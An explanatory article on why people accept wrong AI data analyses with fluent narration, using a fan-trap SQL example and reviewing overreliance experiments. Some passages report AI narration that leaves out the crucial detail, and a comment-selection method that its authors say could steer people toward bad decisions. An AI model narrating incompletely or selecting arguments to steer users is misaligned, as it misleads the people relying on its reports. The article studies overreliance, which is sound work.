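# How fluent narration and confident explanations lead people to accept wrong AI analyses

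## What does it mean to accept a wrong analysis because it reads well?

AI data-analysis assistants answer questions about a set of data in ordinary language. When a person types a question, a language model turns it into a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database runs the query, and the assistant returns a figure along with a narration, which is prose explaining what the assistant did, what it found and what the result means. Far more people can read the narration than the query.

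Research on how people use machine advice predates language models, and much of it concerns overreliance, which means following the machine when it is wrong. Narration gives the problem a new form, because a well-written account of an analysis may make a wrong figure easier to accept, and the reader may have little else to judge it by. Most of the relevant experiments used quiz questions, exam problems and screening decisions, and there is less evidence from data analysis.

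### A query that runs and returns the wrong average

A shop has taken three orders. The owner asks an assistant for the average order value and the number of items sold. The shop's database keeps the order totals in one table, called orders:

| order_id | total |
|---|---|
| 1 | $120 |
| 2 | $80 |
| 3 | $40 |

It keeps the items in another, called order_items, with one row for each item:

| order_id | item |
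|---|---|
| 1 | lamp |
| 1 | shade |
| 1 | rug |
| 2 | chair |
| 3 | vase |
| 3 | candle |

The true average order value is $240 divided by three, or $80. Because the owner also wants a count of items, the assistant joins the two tables and computes both figures from the combined table:

```sql
SELECT AVG(orders.total) AS average_order_value,
       COUNT(*) AS items_sold
FROM orders
JOIN order_items ON order_items.order_id = orders.order_id;
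```

A join pairs each order with each of its items, so the combined table has six rows. The $120 total now appears three times, the $80 total once and the $40 total twice. Those six numbers add up to $520, and their average is $86.67. The assistant then writes:

> Your average order value was $86.67, and you sold six items. I matched each order to its items and averaged the order totals.

Little in these results would make the owner suspect an error. The item count is right, and the average is well within the range of order values and only about 8% too high. If the owner had asked for total revenue, the answer would have been $520 instead of $240, and the owner would probably have noticed.

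The size of the error follows a simple rule. If n is the number of items in an order and t is its total, the joined table gives

wrong average = true average + Cov(n, t) / mean(n)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities rise and fall together. In the shop the covariance is 13.33 and the mean number of items is 2, which yields the extra $6.67. If every order had the same number of items, the average would come out right by luck. If the cheap orders had the most items, it would come out too low. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a help page for its Looker analytics product, has a similar pair of tables in which the join inflates a sum from $124.84 to $223.44. Averaging the same rows would give $37.24, against a true $41.61. So a reader cannot learn to discount such averages by some fixed amount.

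Data engineers call this mistake a fan trap. The analysis runs without a warning and returns a believable result. Tests on small samples can miss the error because the join repeats nothing when each record has only one match (Karayannidis, 2026, *Pipeline Denotational Design*). Real data do not expose it either, because a person has to know roughly what the figure should be to recognise that it is inflated, and someone who knew that might not have needed to ask (Karayannidis, 2026, *Grain Theory*). Similar mistakes seem to be common in AI-written queries. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a test of a system that translates questions into SQL, found 174 queries that ran normally and returned the wrong result. An estimated 60–70% of them aggregated at the wrong level or left out a grouping.

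### From question to prose

The owner's request passed through four forms, and different people tend to look at different ones.

| Form | In the shop example | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | average order value and items sold | the manager who asked |
| Query | the SQL with the join | a programmer |
| Result | 86.67 and 6, with the tables behind them | an analyst |
| Prose | "Your average order value was $86.67 …" | the manager, and often everyone else first |

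A language model turns the question into a query, the database runs that query exactly, and the model writes up the result. In the shop's case, the model made the mistake when it wrote the query. Every later step worked as designed, so the prose gives the number that the database returned.

Commercial products show users the prose first. *Use a Genie space to explore business data* describes Genie, a Databricks chat interface for business teams that automatically adds a plain-language summary of the result. Users can expand a section to see the steps that led to the query, and can click "Show code" to see the SQL. Databricks also advises them to check the accuracy of responses. Google Cloud's *Converse with Looker data* describes a similar tool for people with no expertise in business intelligence. A button labelled "How was this calculated?" opens a plain-text account of the fields, calculations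 and filters behind an answer. This account is more detailed than a summary, but a manager who distrusts the answer is given only more prose to check it with.

The right-hand column of the table is a rough guide. The best evidence for it is *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), in which 22 professionals checked AI-generated analyses in a prototype that showed the explanation and kept the code behind a button. One software engineer said, "as a developer, just let me look at the code." Some participants who struggled with the code preferred the explanation, and people with a background in handling data tended to go to the tables. Job titles predicted these preferences only loosely. One program manager, a self-described "data guy", went straight to the numbers, while another found the written explanations concrete and precise.

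Gu and colleagues also describe a hypothetical analyst, Alex, who asks an assistant how many items bought in November were returned. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code without fully understanding it and accepts the assistant's answer of 5. Two of Alex's colleagues who did the work by hand got 2. The assistant had counted units, but Alex wanted the number of distinct products.

### Measuring acceptance

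Readers accept an output when they treat it as correct, for example by ticking a box in an experiment or pasting a figure into a slide at work. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that readers accept. Most studies of overreliance use this rate or a similar measure.

Two related studies count different things. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether an AI system's answers to hard exam problems were right, and counted every wrong answer they accepted. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, counted only cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's, reasoning that advice can't change anything when the two already agree. The shop owner had no figure in mind beforehand, so counting every accepted wrong answer fits that case better.

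A false acceptance rate means little without the rate at which the same person accepts correct outputs. Someone who rejects every output has a perfect false acceptance rate but gets no use from the tool. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell one kind of thing from another, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues built on that work to analyse how people take AI advice.

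The model supposes that each output leaves the reader with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs tend to leave stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two sets overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The reader accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Let H be the share of right outputs that the reader accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

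c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(40%) is about −0.25. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and measures how well the reader tells right analyses from wrong ones. When d′ is zero, the reader accepts both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting analyses, whatever their quality.

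Suppose a group of readers accepts 70% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. After a change to the narration, they accept 80% and 52%.

| | Accept right (H) | Accept wrong (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |

The readers have become more willing to accept any analysis, right or wrong, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, has hardly changed. A company that tracked only how often they accepted right outputs would see a ten-point improvement.

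The sign of c depends on what a study treats as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same theory to people checking AI-assisted work, but there a hit is an error that the checker corrects, so a reader who readily accepts work has a high c rather than a low one. It describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. This seems right, since no single value of c is correct for every task.

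### When more trust helps and when it hurts

Whether the readers in the table are better off depends on how often the assistant is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 90 of every 100 outputs are right, the change leads readers to accept nine more right outputs and 1.2 more wrong ones. They are better off if both mistakes do equal harm, but worse off if acting on a wrong figure does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, because 1.2 times ten exceeds nine. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, they would be better off even with that tenfold difference in harm.

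Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about advice in general. Leaning towards an AI's advice tends to improve people's final answers when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can make them worse when it is less accurate. In one data set they reanalysed, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to trust it more. A rise in trust alone is therefore not evidence of harm, and researchers also need to check how people handled the wrong outputs.

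A common way of looking can mislead, however. It is natural to ask what share of the accepted outputs turned out to be wrong. If q is the share of outputs that are right, the answer is

wrong share of accepted outputs = (1 − q)F / [qH + (1 − q)F]

With q fixed, this share falls whenever H grows proportionally faster than F, even if F itself rises. This happened in a study by Palod and colleagues, who call the share "false trust". The study had 25 people in each group, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who saw the answer with an explanation arguing for it accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer (74.0% against 60.4%) and more wrong ones (58.0% against 54.2%), but a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong (43.9% against 47.3%). By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 0.16 to 0.44 and c fell from about −0.18 to −0.42, which suggests that the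 explanation made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also readier to accept answers in general. Because the groups are small, the direction of these differences matters more here than their size.

The wrong share can also be low because the tool is accurate, even when readers accept many of its errors. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, and its readers accept 80% of its right outputs (H) and 52% of its wrong ones (F), only 3.3% of what they accept is wrong. That looks like careful reading, but they accepted more than half of the wrong analyses. F is therefore the main number to look at, alongside H, when asking whether good prose leads readers to accept bad analyses.

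### Plausible and faithful explanations

None of these measures depends on whether the narration was true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called for researchers to distinguish between the qualities people want from an explanation, including plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the answer.

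In the shop, the assistant could have written, "I added up the three order totals and divided by three." This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the calculation it describes gives $80. The assistant could also have written, "I averaged the order total over six rows, one for each item, so an order with three items counts three times." This explanation is faithful, and although the answer is still wrong, the owner has a fair chance of seeing why. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models in general can give a faithful explanation with an incorrect answer.

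The assistant's actual sentence, about matching each order to its items and averaging the totals, is harder to classify as faithful or unfaithful. Nothing in it is false, but it leaves out the repetition, the one detail that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and this sentence supports their view.

How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees the flaw. Similarly, "matched each order to its items" will reassure most managers but may worry an analyst who has run into a fan trap before.

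Data analysis is easier to check than most other uses of language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test of faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation. Ordinary users can rarely run such a test on a model's internal workings, but anyone who can read SQL can test a query by comparing the narration with the code, running the code again and counting the rows. A programmer could do this for the shop's owner in a few minutes, but the owner would first need a reason to doubt the $86.67.

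## Do people accept more wrong answers when an explanation is attached?

The simplest test is to show some people an AI system's answer alone, show others the same answer with an explanation, and count the wrong answers each group accepts. Researchers have made this comparison, or one close to it, with trivia questions, exam problems, used-car prices, predictions about income and crime, and entries to a competition for social ventures. In most of these studies, people accepted the AI's correct answers more often when an explanation was attached. The effect on wrong answers was smaller and less certain, and did not appear in some comparisons.

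Palod and colleagues trace the question to work such as *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). In that paper, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the system was right. Explanations at that time were often scores for each input, or maps of the parts of an image that mattered most. A language model can write a fluent paragraph defending any answer, so the explanations in newer experiments are closer to the narration that accompanies a data analysis.

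### Trivia answers with and without reasons

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest clean comparison. In the experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta also answered every question, getting half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Each person saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and wasn't told during the experiment which answers were right.

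The researchers prepared the responses in advance. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They then made a second version of each response by deleting the explanation, so both versions made the same claim. They also registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

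| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of the accuracy rates for right and wrong answers.)

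People agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues wanted people to need Theta's help, so they kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly. On such questions the wrong answer tends to sound more natural, and when Theta was wrong, it confirmed what many people already believed. The choice of questions also left few people for an explanation to mislead, since only 21.8% rejected a wrong answer that came with no support.

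Without links, the explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points (p = .002) and with wrong answers by 4.6. The rise for wrong answers is less certain. If the two rates came from separate groups of 308 people, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +11 points. With links, the explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points. Averaged across the two comparisons, the rise is 6.7 points for wrong answers, with an interval of roughly 2 to 11, and 8.8 points for right ones. Together, the comparisons are therefore better evidence that explanations increase false acceptance than the comparison without links alone.

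Fewer people also wrote a follow-up question when they saw an explanation. When Theta was right and gave no links, 71.4% of people who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 28.2% of those who saw an explanation. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%. Explanations also made people more confident in their own final answers, raising the average from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale when Theta was wrong.

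In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely on 48 tasks. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong on 13 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it on nine of those. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, and had people repeat the tasks. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that asking the same system more questions is a weak check on its answers.

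Some of the gap in the main experiment may reflect distrust of unexplained answers rather than the persuasive power of explanations. In their closing comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one wrote that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Commercial assistants rarely give unexplained answers, so comparing kinds of explanation is at least as useful as comparing an explanation with none.

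### Exam problems beyond the reader's reach

The study by Palod and colleagues, with its groups of about 25 people, allows both comparisons. It gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, so that participants could follow an explanation but not easily solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

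Three other groups took part besides the one that saw only the answer and the one that saw an argument for it. One saw the reasoning trace, the raw text that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering. Another saw a short summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial products display. The third saw an argument for the answer and one against it. The table also lists sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from the acceptance rates.

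| Shown with the answer | Accepted right | Accepted wrong | 95% interval for wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 44–64% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 48–67% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 44–63% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 41–61% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 37–57% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

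Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. "Persuasive" fits the trace and the one-sided argument, which both made people accept more answers overall, but it hardly fits the summary, whose readers accepted 58.5% of answers, compared with 57.3% for people who saw no explanation.

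The description "not informative" is harder to accept, because the results, taken at face value, show that the reasoning trace was useful. Sensitivity was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and the trace did as well as the two-sided version on this measure. Readers of each judged about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. Readers of the trace accepted 14.6 points more right answers than the group with no explanation, and almost the same share of wrong ones.

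The results are also imprecise, because each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements. The one-sided argument raised false acceptance by 3.8 points, plus or minus about 14 points. The paper's introduction reports a significant increase in "false trust" compared with no explanation, but by the paper's own measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The regressions compare each group only with the two-sided group, so they do not test whether an ordinary explanation is worse than none.

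Four of the eight problems were the same for every participant, so differences on those four could not come from some people drawing harder problems. However, the reported results pool these four with the four that varied. The regressions help by adjusting for differences between problems, but a separate analysis of the shared problems would have been a cleaner test.

Readers called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, more than for any other kind of explanation. But a separate model had written that argument afterwards, knowing only the problem and the answer, so it was less faithful than the reasoning trace, which came from the model that answered. Readers called the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases, the lowest share for any kind.

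People also accepted more answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so rejecting them was usually correct, and the difference in accuracy does not show that unhelpful explanations improve people's judgment. The results do suggest that a company should not use "Was this explanation helpful?" to measure whether its explanations help users find errors.

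The effect may also depend on what the reader knows. On problems people said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided argument and 58.9% with the trace. On problems they said they could solve at once, the order reversed. They judged 80.0% correctly with no explanation, 76.9% with the argument and 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups must be very small, and people's claims to know the answer may be unreliable, so the pattern needs to be tested again before it is relied on.

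### Recommendations about a case the reader can see

In both experiments so far, people had little information besides the AI's response. A manager reading an analysis often has some knowledge of the business too, and can perhaps see the data. Two studies are closer to that situation because they showed people the facts of the case alongside the AI's recommendation.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none worked in the trade. They saw photographs, technical details and the asking price, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. Half also saw a short explanation from the model.

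Explanations raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). Acceptance of wrong verdicts went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = .515). Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong verdicts, and they warn against concluding that explanations helped people to recognise errors.

The interval around the result for wrong verdicts runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8, so the study is compatible both with no effect and with the 6.7-point rise among the trivia players. The interval is wide partly because most of the AI's verdicts were right. Each person saw only four wrong ones, and the whole experiment included only 16 cars that the AI had misjudged.

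In the same experiment, another kind of supporting material had a much larger effect. Some participants saw the overall verdict along with two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. When those two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of wrong overall verdicts from 62.5% to 75.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. The same model had also produced both verdicts, so they were not really independent. People nevertheless seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation.

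The other study, *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found no clear effect of prose. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional statistical model gave a recommendation, which was right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then commented on each fact in the person's profile. For example, it wrote that ten years of education was perhaps slightly low for a well-paid job and made a high income less likely.

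One group saw no comments from GPT-4, another saw them one at a time in random order, and a third saw them all at once. Among 134 people in the income task and 150 in the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in how often they followed wrong recommendations, or in how often they rejected right ones, even though GPT-4's prompt described the study's aim as enhancing human trust in the AI system's advice.

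Several things could explain this result. The groups had only 40 to 61 people, so a rise of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Participants had also practised on five cases with feedback, which gave them some idea of how to judge for themselves. And GPT-4's comments did not always support the recommendation. If a profile combined a professional job with a low level of education, for example, the comments would conflict. Taken together, they were closer to a list of considerations than to an argument. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a single confident explanation of why an answer is right, which is what a data-analysis assistant usually provides.

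### Judgements with no answer key

Every experiment so far scored people against a correct answer. Much professional work has no such answer, so an explanation can change decisions without anyone being able to tell whether they got worse.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a study with MIT Solve, which holds annual competitions for social ventures. They recruited 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community to screen 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. Screeners decided whether each entry should pass to the next round, working either without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale from it.

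In an early version of the paper, the researchers report that screeners with AI help, with or without a written rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without AI help. That figure measures the effect of AI advice in general, while the difference between the two AI groups measures the effect of the rationale. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

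The study cannot establish whether those 12 points reflect overreliance. Lane and colleagues point out that creative evaluation has no ground truth of the usual kind, so nobody can sort the recommendations into right and wrong and calculate a false acceptance rate. Some of the rationales may have drawn attention to real weaknesses. The experiment does show that plausible prose can influence people doing real work, including those with relevant expertise.

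Results may differ between the two kinds of criteria because a screener can check a factual claim against the application but has less to check in a paragraph about how promising an idea is. If so, prose should matter most where readers can't check the claims independently. The trivia results are consistent with this, since the questions were factual but participants were not allowed to search for the answers. The records of mouse activity are also consistent with this. When the AI recommended failing an entry for objective reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. But the extra clicks may have resulted from doubt rather than caused it, since someone who already disagrees has a reason to look further.

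### What made people accept fewer wrong answers

Some additions to an answer lowered false acceptance, and comparing them with ordinary explanations helps to show what the ordinary ones lack.

In the trivia experiment, links helped participants more than prose explanations did. Links without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. The links led to real pages that mostly held accurate information, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who followed them could often discover the mistake. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Part of that difference may exist because people chose whether to click, and more careful readers may have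 been more likely to do so.

Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit. Agreement with wrong answers rose back to 76.9%, close to the rate for a bare answer. People clicked slightly less often when they had an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was highest with links alone, but only by about one point over links with an explanation.

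People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers did so. In one, it wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. In another, it wrote that skin contains more water than the lungs, then put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and 73.2% when there was no explanation.

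Readers evidently pay some attention to what an explanation says, because they accepted answers more often with a coherent explanation than with none, but not with an incoherent one. But roughly seven in ten still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even though the passage was under 180 words. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference in acceptance.

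The two-sided explanations in the exam study instead state the doubts directly. Compared with the argument for the answer alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3. Sensitivity rose a little, from 0.44 to 0.54, but the criterion changed more, from −0.42 to −0.19, which is close to its value with no explanation. The argument for an answer had made people more willing to accept it, and adding the argument against mainly cancelled that effect.

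An example in the paper suggests why. The argument against a correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but the AI had made none of them. Such a list reminds readers that mistakes are possible but does not show whether this answer contains one. The statistical support is also mixed. In a regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided one (p = .017), but a simpler comparison of the same rates gave an interval consistent with no difference. The two-sided version was also not significantly better than no explanation at keeping people from accepting wrong answers (p = .156).

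Acceptance of wrong recommendations fell most clearly when an algorithm chose which comments people saw. Li and colleagues built the algorithm after their first experiment to select from GPT-4's comments. It estimated the correct decision by combining the statistical model's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. It then used records of how earlier participants had reacted to the comments to pick those most likely to lead the reader to that decision. In a new experiment with 447 people in the income task and 397 in the reoffending task, those who saw the selected comments followed fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no comments (p = .028 and p = .002).

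The algorithm worked largely by choosing whether to show comments for or against the recommendation. In the income task, 51% of the comments it showed supported the recommendation when the recommendation was right, but only 21% did so when it was wrong. GPT-4 had written all of the comments, and their style did not depend on which ones the algorithm chose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could steer people towards bad decisions just as easily. The method also requires a reasonable estimate of the right answer, and a system that had one could often correct its recommendation instead.

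### A general rise or a special pull towards wrong answers

Explanations could increase false acceptance in two ways. They could make people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Or they could increase acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, perhaps because a smooth account hides signs of a mistake that people would otherwise notice. In signal detection terms, the first is a lower criterion with unchanged sensitivity, and the second is lower sensitivity.

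The published rates allow a rough test. Suppose that an explanation changes only people's readiness to accept. Sensitivity then stays at its value without the explanation, and the new acceptance rate for right answers, H′, fixes what the new rate for wrong answers should be:

expected F′ = Φ(z(H′) − d′)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. In the used-car study, d′ was 0.27 without explanations. With explanations, acceptance of right verdicts rose to 74.6%, for which z is 0.66. Subtracting 0.27 from 0.66 gives 0.39, which corresponds to 65.3%. If the explanations had only made people more accepting, acceptance of wrong verdicts should have risen from 60.0% to about 65.3%, but it rose to 62.3%.

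| Comparison | Accepted right | Accepted wrong | Expected for wrong if only readiness changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, without links | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | 86.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% | 68.6% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 65.3% |

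In three of the four comparisons, people accepted fewer wrong answers than we would expect if explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. In the fourth, they accepted slightly more. The calculation treats each group as a single reader, and the samples are too small to draw much from the differences. Still, nothing here suggests that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers in particular. The results look more like a general rise in acceptance, possibly with a small gain in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

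A general rise in acceptance can do a good deal of harm when readers are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader with a d′ of 2 who accepts 70% of right answers would accept only 7% of wrong ones. If a good explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 80%, acceptance of wrong ones would rise to 12%. For a reader with a d′ of 0.25, the same change would raise acceptance of wrong answers from 61% to 72%. The participants in these experiments were much more like the second reader. The highest d′ in any of the comparisons was 0.57, and in the trivia study without links it was below zero, so participants could hardly accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones.

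The experiments made it hard for participants to tell right answers from wrong ones by their explanations. Kim and colleagues used the same prompt to have ChatGPT argue for both right and wrong answers, and the one-sided arguments in the exam study came from a model told to defend whatever answer it received. When there were no links, the trivia players rated the justifications for Theta's right answers 5.52 out of 7 on average, and those for its wrong answers 5.51.

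## Does it matter how long, confident or persuasive the explanation is?

Commercial assistants rarely give an answer without prose, so researchers have also compared different kinds of prose. They have tried to keep the answer the same while varying the length, tone, expressed confidence, arguments and amount of reasoning.

The strongest evidence is that people believe an answer less when it comes with "I am not sure", and that they change their view of an answer depending on whether the explanation argues for or against it. Longer explanations also make people more confident. A large experiment found no clear effect from a more persuasive tone, and the evidence on showing a model's full reasoning is mixed.

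Few of these experiments report a false acceptance rate. Some asked people how likely an answer was to be right, and others recorded test scores or changes in belief. These measures are related to acceptance, but a reader can feel more confident in an answer without changing what they do with it.

### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to do well without help.

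The researchers compared these estimates with a number that participants never saw, which was the probability the model itself assigned to its answer. They looked first at calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. To measure it, they sorted the estimates into bins and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − share correct in bin b|

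where n_b is the number of estimates in a bin and N is the total. If people gave an average probability of 90% to a group of answers and only 60% of them were right, that group's error would be 30 points. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's. People's error was much larger, at about 29 points for GPT-3.5's answers, and on the multiple-choice questions it came mainly from overestimating the models.

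The choice of questions explains some of this overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who expected a well-known chatbot to perform as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it concerns whether people gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. It is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The bell-curve model used for d′ gives d′ = √2 × z(AUC), which allows a rough comparison with the studies of acceptance.

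| Source of the answers | AUC, model's probabilities | AUC, people's estimates | d′, model | d′, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

People were about as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones as in the exam study by Palod and colleagues. The models' own probabilities separated the two far better, but their ordinary explanations did not convey this information to readers.

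In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reason. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reason.

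The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers calculated that the data were about four times as likely if length did not affect discrimination as if it did. In signal detection terms, longer explanations lowered the criterion but did not change sensitivity. The mere presence of an explanation seemed to have the same effect in most of the studies of acceptance.

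Readers may have responded to the extra detail and reasons in the long explanations rather than to the number of words. The researchers told the model to use as few words as possible for the short versions but gave it no instruction about length for the long ones, so the long versions contained more content. The researchers also measured confidence but do not report whether length changed how often people chose the model's answer. People chose it in 82% of their multiple-choice responses overall, which left little room for an increase.

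### Stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded by starting each one with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They spread these phrases evenly across the questions, so an explanation could start with "I am sure" even when the model had assigned its answer a low probability.

People's confidence rose with each step in the explanation's wording from doubt to certainty. This held for all three models and both kinds of question, and in every case the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording mattered than if it did not. No other result about the style of explanations has been repeated across so many conditions in a single study.

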